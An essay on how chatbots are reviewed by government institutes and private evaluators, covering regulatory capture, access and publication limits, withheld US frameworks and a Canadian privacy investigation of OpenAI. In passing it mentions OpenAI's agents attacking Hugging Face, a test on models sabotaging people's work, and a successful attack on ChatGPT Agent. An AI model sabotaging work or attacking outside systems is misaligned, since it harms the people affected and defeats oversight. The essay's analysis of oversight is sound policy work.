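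A chatbot is easier to test than a factory in one respect, because testers can repeat the same conversation hundreds of times and try it on several products on the same day. A government could therefore run a fairer trial than the EPA ever had. It could find faults in 20 areas, choose ten at random to discuss with the company, and retest all 20 a few months later. If the company had improved much more in the ten areas they discussed, the review would be the most likely reason. The government would have to keep the faults in the other ten areas secret until the retest, which would be indefensible if any of them put lives at risk.

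## Can a reviewer stay independent of the companies it needs?

A public body that needs companies to cooperate may start to protect that cooperation, even if nobody bribes or threatens it, and its judgement can suffer. For example, OSHA let workplaces with bad safety records stay in its award programme at a time when it wanted the programme to grow. In the extreme case, known as capture, the body comes to serve the interests of the companies it oversees.

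*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, who defines regulatory capture more broadly, as the process by which special interests affect state intervention "in any of its forms". A company could gain from capturing the British, American or Canadian institute even though none of them can fine anyone. Canada's government, for example, put off its decision on regulation until it had its institute's findings, so a lenient report on OpenAI could have delayed a law. Hersey (2025), writing for the regulatory news service MLex, saw the closer ties that OpenAI and Anthropic were building with testing bodies as part of an effort to prevent strict rules.

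### Exposure to capture and softened findings

An institute is exposed to capture if it has reasons to please a company. It softens a finding if it leaves out a fault or describes it as less serious than the evidence shows. Most public criticism is about exposure to capture, because outsiders can look up a budget or a tester's former employer but almost never see a draft report.

A favourable report is weaker evidence that a reviewer is captured than a leaked draft describing a serious fault that the final report omits without explanation. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that a reviewer is captured. If captured reviewers write favourable reports 90% of the time, and independent ones 60% of the time because many products deserve them, a favourable report should raise the observer's suspicion only to about 27%. If leaked drafts reveal such an omission in 30% of captured reviews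 and 2% of independent ones, a leak of this kind should raise it from 20% to about 79%. These numbers are invented, but the leaked draft would be more informative under any realistic ones.

No such draft from any of the three institutes is known to be public, nor is any other evidence that they softened a finding about a chatbot. This is only mildly reassuring, because the institutes publish so little about individual companies that a softened finding would be hard to spot. Their exposure to company influence is easier to document.

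| | US centre | UK institute | Canadian institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | $10 million a year | About eight times the US centre's | 50 million Canadian dollars over five years |
| Parent body | NIST, part of the Commerce Department | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | The federal department for industry and science |
| Names since it was founded | Three | Two | One |
| What companies provide | Models, some with safeguards removed | Models, private tools and details of safeguards | Material from OpenAI, and a partnership with Cohere |

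### Dependence on access

A company may be less helpful the next time if a tester criticises it. METR, a non-profit evaluator, was unusually open about this problem in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to confidential information about how they used and monitored those models. The companies had no right to approve the industry-wide report, and METR considered this an improvement on earlier arrangements. But any company could have withdrawn partway through without the public hearing about it, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company started and then left. The companies could also remove confidential details about themselves, and METR pointed out a removal only if it thought the details were highly relevant to its conclusions.

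METR acknowledged that its need for good relationships with the companies had influenced these terms and some of its later decisions. It contested removals only when it had fairly strong reasons, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, but it stands by its conclusions.

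A careful evaluator would drop weak claims, so these omissions are innocent if METR would also have dropped equally weak claims that flattered a company. Readers cannot check whether it would have. Still, the omissions are closer to evidence of softening than anything public about the three government institutes, and they are known only because METR voluntarily disclosed them.

Companies have also limited evaluators' access to details of their models and demanded results within very short deadlines, according to reports cited in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), a November paper about outside bodies that would check AI systems. An evaluator with only a few days can run tests it has already prepared but has no time to follow up a strange result the way the US centre did with ChatGPT Agent.

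In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed editorial independence for outside evaluators. A month later, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that the companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, citing two people familiar with the negotiations. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to a rival. That fear may be sincere, but keeping a trade secret out of a review can also remove information that readers need to judge a risk.

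If an institute dropped a request or a finding after a company hinted that it might stop cooperating, that would suggest capture. But an institute might also drop a request because it covered more private messages than the review needed. A dated record of each request, the company's reply and the institute's reason for dropping any request would help an auditor tell which had happened. The Canadian institute was negotiating with OpenAI over access in April 2026, but there is no public record of what it asked for or gave up.

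### Staff who move between institutes and companies

Many people who know how to test advanced chatbots learned at the companies that make them. Kalkar and colleagues, citing earlier research, write that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with the companies' staff.

The institutes have hired people from AI companies and lost staff to them. Paul Christiano, the US centre's first head of AI safety, had worked at OpenAI, and Elizabeth Kelly, its first director, joined Anthropic after leaving the government. The UK institute hired Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to lead research. None of these moves shows that anyone treated a past or future employer leniently. An institute that refused to hire from the companies would have few candidates who understood the products.

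An auditor could look for capture by comparing what a tester wrote about the company that later hired them with what colleagues wrote about the same company. A consistent gap would be suspicious, though the tester might have tested that company's safer products. The hope of a job can also make testers stricter, because finding a fault that is hard to detect is a good way to impress an employer.

The American budget makes it harder to keep staff. If a tester costs $300,000 a year, including overheads, $10 million pays for 33 of them and leaves almost nothing for computers. A centre that small may have to rely on a company's equipment and engineers, even if none of its own staff want to work for the company.

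### Influence over what gets tested

A company can avoid an unwelcome finding by keeping reviewers from asking the question. The published American and British tests left out self-harm, for example. Kalkar and colleagues argue that developers' priorities strongly influence which questions evaluators ask, and that the focus on catastrophes draws attention away from more common harms. They cite a draft bill that Anthropic pitched to Congress, under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. The eight deaths in Tumbler Ridge are far below the bill's threshold for deaths.

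The UK institute moved in the same direction. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) counts two shifts in its mandate within 15 months, from AI safety in general towards national security, and argues that the name change in February 2025 took civil society's concerns out of its scope. Even if companies welcomed the narrower mandate, they may not have asked for it. A government has its own reasons to put biological weapons first, because one failure could kill thousands of people and few outside groups have the secret information needed to test for the risk.

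If an institute dropped a plan to test crisis messages after a company objected, that would be better evidence of capture. No such case is known.

Companies also help fund some of the UK institute's wider work. In July 2025 the British government named Anthropic and Amazon Web Services among the backers of the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for AI safety research led by the institute. The fund pays for outside research, not the institute's tests of Claude. It therefore gives Anthropic no obvious say over the test results, but the institute's staff might still hesitate to embarrass a donor.

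### A shared outlook

Reviewers can also come to think like the people they review, even if they want nothing from them. *Both eyes open* (2023), which studies how competing private regulators might oversee AI, warns that recruiting from a common pool can lead to group-think about which risks matter. Kalkar and colleagues cite research that found that evaluators and company staff often have the same friends, professional networks and ideas about AI risk.

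Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics also object to evaluators' ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put great effort into preventing AI catastrophes. This outlook doesn't necessarily help the companies. A reviewer who fears that AI will escape human control may be very strict about that risk but pay little attention to a lonely user who spends every evening with a chatbot.

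Agreement between reviewers and company staff proves little, because competent people should often agree about the same evidence. It would be more worrying if reviewers repeatedly missed faults that a crisis-line worker or police officer found in the same files. A reviewer who had worked under a rule like OpenAI's old referral threshold might have checked only whether staff followed it, while someone from a threat assessment team might have questioned the rule itself.

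Kalkar and colleagues suggest mixing simulated cases into evaluators' ordinary work without telling them which ones are tests. An institute could add a few old police files in which specialists had already agreed on the right decision, then check whether its reviewers reach the same decision.

### Political pressure to favour a national industry

The US centre's mandate to guard American technology against foreign regulation already inclines it to favour the national industry. Its leadership has also been unsettled. Collin Burns lasted less than a week as director, and his successor, Chris Fall, left after three months without giving a reason, according to 24matins' *Le patron des standards IA aux États-Unis s’en va* (2026). Fall's resignation left the centre with no permanent head (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). NIST's director, Arvind Raman,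 took over temporarily in July 2026, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026).

A centre with an acting head may find it harder to defend an unwelcome finding against the department that oversees it. But no public evidence links either departure to a finding about a company, so the turnover is a sign of weakness but doesn't show that the centre softened a report.

In September 2025 the centre published its own critical evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, but left OpenAI and Anthropic to describe the faults it had found in their products. The centre may have been favouring American companies, or it may have been keeping a promise of confidentiality to the two that had shown it private systems. It owed DeepSeek no confidentiality because anyone could download the company's models. Stronger evidence of favouritism would be harsher language about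 a Chinese model than about an American one that had failed the same test equally often.

The Canadian institute's parent department promotes Canadian industry, which would be a reason to doubt the independence of a review of its partner Cohere. National loyalty would not protect OpenAI, an American company, and might even make Canada more willing to criticise it. In Britain, ministers also have a reason to avoid offending American companies, because the business secretary fears losing access to foreign technology.

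Political control can also hurt the companies. In June 2026 the Commerce Department, which the US centre is part of, made Anthropic suspend two models. A centre that followed such a department's wishes would lack independence, but it would be odd to say Anthropic had captured it.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Reviewers also need company employees who will speak to them openly. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report. The company called the matter a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details.

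The researchers disagreed. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he had received no more details. Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure that advanced AI can still be monitored. The three said in a letter that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believes that OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

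The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI could have invited METR in and still had a valid complaint if an employee sent METR something outside the agreed terms. A company could also use a vague confidentiality rule to punish someone for being too frank. To decide, an outsider would need to see the policy, the messages and OpenAI's instructions to its staff about METR.

The effect on later reviews may not depend on the answer. The researchers feared that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals had discouraged employees from speaking freely about safety. An employee who read the news and didn't know exactly which rule Korbak had broken would have good reason to say less to the next evaluator. A written review agreement could reduce this risk if it specified what staff may discuss and included a promise not to punish them for honest answers within those limits. In a voluntary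 review, however, it would be up to the company to keep that promise.

OpenAI kept working with outside evaluators, and on 16 November it signed agreements with four of them, including METR. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the agreements fell short of Sam Altman's promise of employee-level access.

### The case for working closely together

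A reviewer kept at a distance from the company may find less. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures and controls as on the model, and a tester who sees only the finished model can't examine those. Apollo wants evaluators to have the same access as employees. It has an interest in the outcome, since it has taken steps towards becoming an embedded evaluator itself, but the hidden decision in the Tumbler Ridge case supports its point.

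Close access can also make criticism more credible. METR reviewed a 2025 report by Anthropic on the risk that Anthropic's models might sabotage people's work. It judged that the report's redactions were justified on balance, but criticised parts of the reasoning. An outsider could not have usefully assessed the redactions without seeing the redacted text.

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) acknowledges the danger of capture but suggests that institutes can work well with companies because they leave regulation to other agencies. Engineers may admit more to someone who can't fine their employer. Pilots likewise report to NASA, which can't punish them, but the programme depends on the FAA's power to do so. At the time of the Tumbler Ridge shooting, Canada had no such regulator for chatbots to back up a cooperative institute.

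### A seat for public-interest groups

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued in *Responsive Regulation* (1992) that the conditions that encourage cooperation also encourage capture. An official who deals with the same company for years, and has discretion over how strictly to treat it, can reward honesty and get problems fixed without going to court. But that relationship and discretion also make it easy for the official to start doing the company favours. Ayres and Braithwaite wanted to keep the benefits of cooperation, so they proposed bringing in a third party to watch the relationship.

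Their proposal gives a public-interest group all the information the regulator has, a place in the regulator's negotiations with the company, and the same legal standing as the regulator to sue the company. A company would then have to win over two bodies instead of one. If the group became too friendly with the company, a rival group could compete to replace it.

A voluntary review could offer the first two rights by agreement. The third would need a law, because a company that rejects the reviewer's advice on police referrals breaks no enforceable rule. Without a law, the reviewer could still object publicly if its confidentiality agreement allowed it.

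For a chatbot, choosing the group is difficult because the public's interests conflict. Victims' families may want OpenAI to report more users to the police, while privacy groups may want it to report fewer. Giving only one group a seat would bias the review towards reporting too many users or too few, so there should probably be at least two seats. A mental health organisation would also have a strong claim to a seat, because it could speak for distressed users.

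Equal access to information is harder to justify when the information is private conversations, because every extra reader intrudes further on users who have done nothing wrong. The groups could instead see everything except the raw messages, including the reviewer's notes, the company's objections and each draft of the report. They would then notice if a serious finding disappeared between drafts, which is evidence of softening that outsiders now lack. But this would slow negotiations and might make the company less frank, especially if one of the groups was also campaigning for a stricter law.

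### Money, jobs, publication and rotation

Independent funding would help private evaluators the most. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic, but said in its announcement that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Kalkar and colleagues compare the usual arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that disliked its rating could take its business to another agency. They want a law that makes AI companies pay into a common fund, which a separate administrator would use to choose and pay evaluators. Evaluators would not earn more for a favourable result or for finding more faults. Some of the four authors work for organisations that evaluate AI or promote evaluation and might gain from such a fund, but that doesn't weaken the comparison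 to credit ratings.

The three institutes already get their core budgets from governments, so a fund would mainly help by paying for more staff and equipment. It would not make a company share its files. The UK institute has by far the largest budget of the three and still lost access to new American models for 17 days.

A cooling-off period would bar testers for a period, such as a year, from joining a company they had reviewed. This would reduce the temptation to please a future employer but also put off good candidates, who could earn more by going straight to the company. An institute could lose fewer candidates by applying the rule only to people who led a review, and by not assigning new recruits to review their former employer's products. Kalkar and colleagues also endorse an existing proposal to exclude evaluators who own shares in the company under review, or whose close relatives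 do.

Companies have considered a different restriction to protect their trade secrets. One idea in the talks that Reuters described would bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This could make a small evaluation group more dependent on a single company.

A guaranteed right to publish would remove a company's most direct form of influence, its veto over the report. It would need two additions to work well. The reviewer should announce when a company withdraws, because otherwise the company could suppress the whole report by leaving quietly. The reviewer should also be free to conclude that it had too little evidence to judge, as Kalkar and colleagues recommend, so that a company can't get a clean result by withholding files. Even then, the company could respond to a harsh report by refusing the next review.

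Rotating testers brings in people who have no relationship with the company to protect. American law already requires rotation in financial auditing, where the partner leading a public company's audit must change every five years. But chatbots change much faster than company accounts, and a new tester needs time to learn how the product works. A newcomer might have missed the flaws in ChatGPT Agent, for instance. Replacing half the team at a time would keep some knowledge of the product, though an institute with few qualified testers might not have enough people to do it.

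An institute could also check whether its reviewers are softening their findings. Each year it could pick a few finished reviews at random and give the original evidence, but not the conclusions, to a second team with no ties to the company. If the second team kept rating the same faults as more serious, the institute would have good reason to doubt the first team's judgement. The company would have to agree to this before the review began, because the second team would see its confidential material.

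## What does the public get to know?

An independent reviewer can find a serious fault in a chatbot without the public ever hearing about it. Several people, not all of them company employees, can stop a finding from being published.

### Who can stop a finding

Suppose the Canadian institute discovers that ChatGPT's software often misses threats that mix English and French. If the institute had signed a confidentiality agreement covering everything it learned during the review, the public might never find out. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026, already provides for developers to give the government access to new models subject to confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements.

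If the agreement allowed publication, OpenAI would probably still see a draft first. This is sensible, because it might spot a mistake or a detail that would help someone get past the software. But the company might also ask the institute to remove a sentence that was merely embarrassing, and the agreement would determine who made the final decision.

Solomon, the minister, said the institute would report to him, so he could publish its findings, release a summary or withhold them. No report on OpenAI appears to be public so far.

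In the United States, political officials seem to have stopped a series of reports. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* recounts a June 2026 *Wall Street Journal* story, based on unnamed sources, that administration officials had told the US centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government implemented the executive order. By August, members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped. In November, ABC News reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research and, according to two former officials, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worried that the White House might mute findings to please the industry. But OpenAI had publicly urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support, so a missing report doesn't prove that a company blocked it.

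### What information laws let governments withhold

Someone who wants an unpublished report can request it under an access-to-information law. These laws apply to all three institutes, but each has exemptions.

| | Company information that officials can withhold | Internal advice that officials can withhold | Can the public interest override the protection for company information? |
|---|---|---|---|
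| Canada | Trade secrets, and confidential commercial or technical information from a company | Advice to a minister, for 20 years | Yes, for public health, public safety or the environment, but not for trade secrets |
| Britain | Trade secrets, information whose release would harm commercial interests, and information received in confidence | Material on developing government policy | Yes, but only indirectly for information received in confidence |
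| United States | Trade secrets, and confidential commercial information from a company | Internal deliberations and legal advice | No general override |

All three laws also protect personal information and police investigations.

Under Canada's Access to Information Act, officials can't use the exemption for company information to withhold the results of product tests that the government ran, unless it ran them as a paid service. If a court ruled that a chatbot is a product, the institute could not cite OpenAI's commercial interests to withhold the results of its own tests of threats in mixed English and French. It could still withhold the settings of OpenAI's software. It might also withhold the results under the exemption for advice to a minister, which the rule on product tests doesn't override. But officials may choose to release advice, so Solomon could not say that this exemption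 forced him to keep the report secret.

British and American law also tend to protect information that a company hands over more than information that officials find themselves. Britain's exemption for confidences covers only information that a public body obtained from someone else, and the American exemption for commercial information has a similar limit. Companies therefore find it hardest to keep evidence secret when a government gathers it by testing a chatbot through ordinary accounts.

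The company can still delay the release of records. When Canadian officials plan to release records that may contain a company's confidential information, they must notify the company, which can object and then ask the Federal Court to stop the release. A bereaved family could wait many months for a document even if the company lost.

Officials are generally supposed to release the harmless parts of a document and withhold only the rest. Protect Democracy relied on this rule when it asked the US government for its framework for reviewing advanced AI models.

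### The framework the White House withheld

The June executive order gave officials 60 days to create this framework. On 4 August 2026, the day after the White House called it final, staff from Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies went to Washington to go over the text. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish it. Customers of the companies that might take part therefore could not learn the rules of the review.

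Protect Democracy sued on 1 September to enforce its request (*Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). The White House science office soon produced 132 pages. Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the pages revealed almost nothing except that two senior technology officials had taken part in the discussions.

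Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to the framework, its legal basis, the "trusted partners" chosen to receive models early, and the terms for joining a related clearinghouse. On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, which totaled 60 pages. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government refused despite a September agreement with the group.

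The government did have to list what it was withholding. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), the list contains:

- the framework itself, which is seven pages long and dated 31 July, withheld on grounds that include national security, a 2015 cybersecurity law and the privacy of internal deliberations
- a seven-page draft of an executive order from May, which the government cited as the record of its legal authority
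- 28 emails and letters to AI companies about which partners could receive a model early, withheld partly because the names came from confidential customer lists

The government argued that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security" and that it could not separate any harmless passages from the rest. The first claim may be true of some passages, such as any that specify how well a model must be able to hack before officials want to see it. The second is harder to accept, because the framework probably repeats some of the public executive order, which outlines the review, and a rule on whether a company may withdraw would not help a hacker. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's reasons.

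On 9 September, critics of the secrecy, ranging from the liberal Center for American Progress to the conservative Americans for Prosperity, wrote to Trump asking for the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) accepts that the government may have legitimate reasons to withhold some parts. The groups argued that Congress needed the information they requested to write a law, and warned that smaller AI developers would be at a disadvantage if only the largest companies knew the rules.

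### Four ways a finding reaches people

An institute's own report is usually the most useful, because the testers can explain their methods and other experts can look for mistakes. In his *CAISI Letter* (2026), the Republican senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let the US centre keep publishing. He argued that its published work on DeepSeek's security flaws helped businesses avoid unsafe products. He also supported the administration's efforts to protect critical systems, and asked for publication only "to the extent possible".

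The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute has published much less. In July 2026 its website listed one blog post and no evaluation reports. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada says the institute's aims include informing Canadians about AI safety and building their trust, so one would expect it to publish a result eventually.

A company's account of a government test can add details that only the company knows, such as how quickly its engineers fixed a flaw, but the company chooses which flaws to include.

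Private advice to a minister can be franker than a published review, because the reviewer can discuss open security flaws and unfinished police work. It could lead to a better law even if nobody else reads it. But the minister can quote the favourable parts, and the public can't check them against the rest.

Companies have the least control over reports that an audit office writes for legislators. GAO did not need the companies' permission to publish its findings about four popular chatbots. Canada's auditor general and Britain's National Audit Office also report to their parliaments. Because they mainly examine public bodies, they would be better placed to check whether an institute had asked OpenAI for the right records than to test ChatGPT themselves.

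### A checklist from the Canadian institute

In its one blog post, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian AI Safety Institute recommends that evaluators be as open as they safely can. The post belongs to a series by an international network of institutes. The UK AI Security Institute notes that Singapore's contribution to the series covers tests of whole AI systems instead of just the model. A review of ChatGPT would need tests of the whole system.

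The nine questions in the table are based on the Canadian guidance. The answers are for the US centre's 2025 test of ChatGPT Agent, one of the best-documented government tests of a consumer chatbot. OpenAI published the details and NIST confirmed the work in general terms, so the answers draw on both accounts.

| Question | What the public learned about the ChatGPT Agent test |
|---|---|
| Why did the evaluators run the test? | Present: to find security flaws |
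| Which users or situations does it cover? | Present: attacks by a skilled hacker |
| How did they test, and why that way? | Partly present: the order of the work, but not the full method |
| What test material did they use? | Missing, probably for security reasons |
| Which version and settings did they test? | Partly present: the released product, but not its exact settings |
| How uncertain are the results? | Missing: the attack worked about half the time, with no number of attempts |
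| What are the limits of the results? | Partly present: the flaws worked only in certain circumstances |
| Did people check any automated scoring? | Missing, though a successful attack may be easy to recognise |
| What is the evaluators' relationship with the company? | Present: a voluntary partnership |

Without the number of attempts, readers can't tell how precise the success rate is. If the attack worked in 5 of 10 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate would be about 24% to 76%. If it worked in 50 of 100, the interval would be about 40% to 60%. OpenAI had good reason to fix the flaws in either case, but the added precision would matter more if a government wanted to know whether ChatGPT had become better at responding to suicidal users.

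In a similar example from the Canadian institute, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has an uncertainty range of 74% to 89%, so another model that scores 87 may be no better. An evaluator who published only the two scores could make one product look safer than the other without enough evidence that it is.

The guidance does not cover whether the company refused access, edited the report or fixed the faults. That is understandable in advice on describing a test, but people reading about a voluntary review need that information too. OpenAI did include the fix in its account.

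On secrecy, the guidance usefully distinguishes between three audiences. The developer may need every detail of a fault to fix it. Trusted bodies, such as other governments' institutes, may receive sensitive material under controls. The public should get enough to understand the result without learning how to repeat an attack. The institute also recommends holding back some test questions, since a company could otherwise train its model to answer them.

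### When secrecy is justified

The best reason for secrecy is that publishing an unfixed security flaw could help attackers, but this justifies only a temporary delay. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. In 2025 the team also began a trial in which it announces, about a week after reporting a flaw, which product is affected and when the deadline expires. A government could set a similar deadline, with extensions for fixes that require retraining a model.

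The need to protect user privacy doesn't expire in the same way. A reviewer should not publish someone's messages just because a year has passed, even with the name removed. But privacy is a poor reason to withhold totals, such as how many flagged conversations the reviewer read and how many of the staff's decisions seemed wrong.

A police investigation can justify withholding details of one case for a long time, because publishing evidence might influence witnesses or harm a prosecution. A minister who gives this reason could at least name the police force that asked for the delay and promise to reconsider on a set date. The investigation would not usually justify withholding information about a fault that affects every user.

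Companies may also admit less if they expect each admission to appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. This matters in a voluntary review, where a frank employee may be the only person who can explain why staff ignored a warning. The reviewer could protect that employee by leaving out who said what, while still reporting that staff ignored the warning and whether the company has changed its practice.

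Users need current information about the product they are using. ABC News compares AI testing with car safety, where a US agency crashes cars into walls and publishes the data. Publishing AI test results can carry a risk that crash data doesn't, because an attacker could misuse a detailed description of a weak filter. Test results for crisis messages are more like crash data. If ChatGPT gave Canadians the wrong helpline in one test out of ten, publishing that figure would help parents and be of little use to anyone planning harm.

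Victims' families may need much more specific information than a general report on safeguards would provide. A family in Tumbler Ridge would want to know whether OpenAI's software flagged the shooter's second account and what staff did next. A reviewer who knew could tell the families privately once the police agreed, without publishing the shooter's messages.

Legislators need to know whether voluntary cooperation works well enough that no law is needed. A confidential briefing can help them, but they can't quote it to persuade colleagues or voters. The Government of Canada (2026) consulted the public from July to September on what AI companies should disclose and how to track serious incidents, and plans to use the answers to decide what to do next.

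### A minimum public statement

None of these reasons for secrecy justifies publishing nothing. A reviewer could publish five facts after every review without revealing how to exploit a fault. Here is an invented example for a review of how a chatbot handles threats of violence:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Scope | The chatbot as offered in Canada in March and April, with 1,000 test conversations and 200 flagged cases that the reviewer chose at random |
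| Access refused | Staff interviews, because the company cited pending lawsuits |
| Number of findings | Nine, three of them serious |
| Repairs confirmed | The reviewer retested six and found them fixed; the company reports fixing two more; one remains open |
| Next review | 15 October |

A review's scope has to appear beside the number of findings, because a careless review of one feature may find nothing while a thorough review of the whole product finds nine faults. Readers who saw only the totals might prefer the product that received less scrutiny. The reviewer should also define "serious" before starting, for example as a fault that could contribute to a death, so that nobody can change the definition after seeing the results.

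The line about refused access would have been especially useful in Canada. If the institute had published one in the summer of 2026, people would have known whether its negotiations with OpenAI had succeeded, without needing to know what was in the company's protocols. The company could add its reason for refusing, and readers could decide whether privacy or a lawsuit was good enough.

Separating confirmed repairs from those the company has only reported shows how much still depends on the company's word. Legislators can ask about the fault that remains open, and the company has until the next review to fix it.

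Attackers would learn from the statement that at least one fault remained, but they would probably assume that anyway. The risk is greater when the review's scope is narrow. If a review covered only the filter that blocks bomb-making instructions, attackers who read that a fault remained would know exactly where to look. In that case, the reviewer could describe the scope as "safeguards against violence" until the company had fixed the fault, then publish the exact scope.

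From these five facts, a parent could not learn whether a chatbot is safe for a teenager, and a family could not learn why staff ignored a warning. The reviewer should publish more whenever it can do so safely. The company and the government would have to agree on the short version's form and publication date before the review began, so that no one could block it later. They should also agree that the reviewer will publish it if the company withdraws. A company could refuse a review on these terms, and the government could then publish the date of its request and the company's answer.

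## How do reviews backed by law compare?

On 30 April 2026, Solomon said the Canadian institute was still working out what OpenAI would give it. Six days later, four Canadian privacy regulators published a detailed report on ChatGPT, based partly on interviews with OpenAI's staff and the company's internal tests. The regulators had legal powers that the institute lacked, but they had also spent three years on their review, and they examined how OpenAI handled personal information rather than how it responded to threats of violence.

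### The privacy commissioners' investigation

In April 2023 the Privacy Commissioner of Canada opened an investigation into a complaint that OpenAI had used someone's personal information without consent. A month later the commissioner replaced it with a wider investigation, run jointly with the privacy regulators of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta. Their full report, *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta, 2026), covers GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT at the time.

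All four regulators can compel a company to produce evidence, and the three provincial ones can order it to change its practices. The federal commissioner can only recommend changes and has to go to court for a binding order.

OpenAI disputed the regulators' authority. It pointed out that it had no staff or office in Canada before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and argued that privacy law did not cover text people generated for personal use. The regulators rejected the challenge because OpenAI had users and paying subscribers in Canada.

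OpenAI then sent long written submissions through its lawyers. Investigators interviewed several of its employees, some at its San Francisco headquarters. They also tested ChatGPT as ordinary users, working in a government laboratory between November 2023 and May 2024.

Canadian privacy regulators found that OpenAI had collected too much personal information to train its models (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, 2026). The company had taken text from social media and discussion forums, which can reveal people's health or political views and include information about children. Three of the regulators found that OpenAI had not obtained valid consent, and Quebec's found that it had not properly documented how it informed people or obtained their consent. OpenAI had also released the models without a finished policy on how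 long to keep the data.

The regulators accepted that developing ChatGPT was a legitimate purpose and that using people's chats to improve it was proportionate, though three of them thought OpenAI should have asked for express consent.

The investigators also pressed OpenAI on how often ChatGPT made false statements about people. OpenAI's own tests on subjects such as history and mathematics implied that between 20% and 50% of answers were wrong, depending on the model and subject, but the tests did not measure accuracy about individuals. When the investigators asked for figures on individuals, OpenAI referred them to an outside study with an error rate of 3%. The investigators pointed out that this study measured only how well chatbots summarised a document. After further questions, OpenAI confirmed that it had never made the general assessment they were asking about.

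Even with legal powers, the investigators did not get everything. OpenAI told them that it regularly reconsidered whether to keep its training data, but did not supply internal policies or other evidence to support this. The regulators noted the missing evidence and found that OpenAI's retention practices broke the law. In a legal investigation, the regulator can count a missing document against a company that has a duty to show it complied, whereas withholding a document from a voluntary review may simply leave the reviewer with less to report.

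### What OpenAI changed, and what it didn't

OpenAI generally disagreed with the findings but made changes during the investigation. It retired both models, adopted formal retention policies, and began testing the accuracy of answers about notable people. It also built a filter that masks names, phone numbers and other personal details in training text before it is used.

Some of these changes would probably have happened anyway, since AI companies routinely retire old models. The filter is better evidence that the investigation had an effect, because building it took work that few users would notice. But OpenAI was also facing privacy complaints in Europe, so the Canadian investigation may not have been the only cause.

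OpenAI then made further commitments, most with deadlines. By early August 2026 it was to warn people who use ChatGPT without an account that it might review their chats and train models on them. By early November it was to test a safeguard for the children of public figures and make users' downloadable personal data easier to understand. It also promised to send the regulators quarterly reports, with supporting evidence, until it had met every commitment. Anyone can check whether the warning appears, but the public will depend on the regulators to confirm the less visible changes.

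These commitments were weaker than what the regulators had recommended, which shows that even a review backed by law can end in a compromise. The regulators wanted OpenAI to stop collecting training data from sources with a lot of personal information, such as social media, but OpenAI offered the filter instead. They also wanted OpenAI to tell users how accurate ChatGPT's statements about people were, but it offered only a link to an article on accuracy.

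The regulators disagreed about whether OpenAI's commitments were enough. The federal commissioner considered the complaint "conditionally resolved", meaning that OpenAI still had to carry out its commitments. The regulators in British Columbia and Alberta considered it unresolved because their laws have stricter rules on consent, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Backgrounder*. They concluded that OpenAI had not obtained, and could not obtain, consent for the data it took from the web. Quebec's regulator considered some issues conditionally resolved, but not consent or retention.

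ChatGPT therefore stayed available in two provinces whose regulators had found that its models broke the law. Both regulators could issue orders, but they joined the others in monitoring OpenAI's commitments. They may have been reluctant to order OpenAI to obtain consent because it could not do so, and the order might have amounted to a ban. Quebec's regulator kept open the option of issuing orders later.

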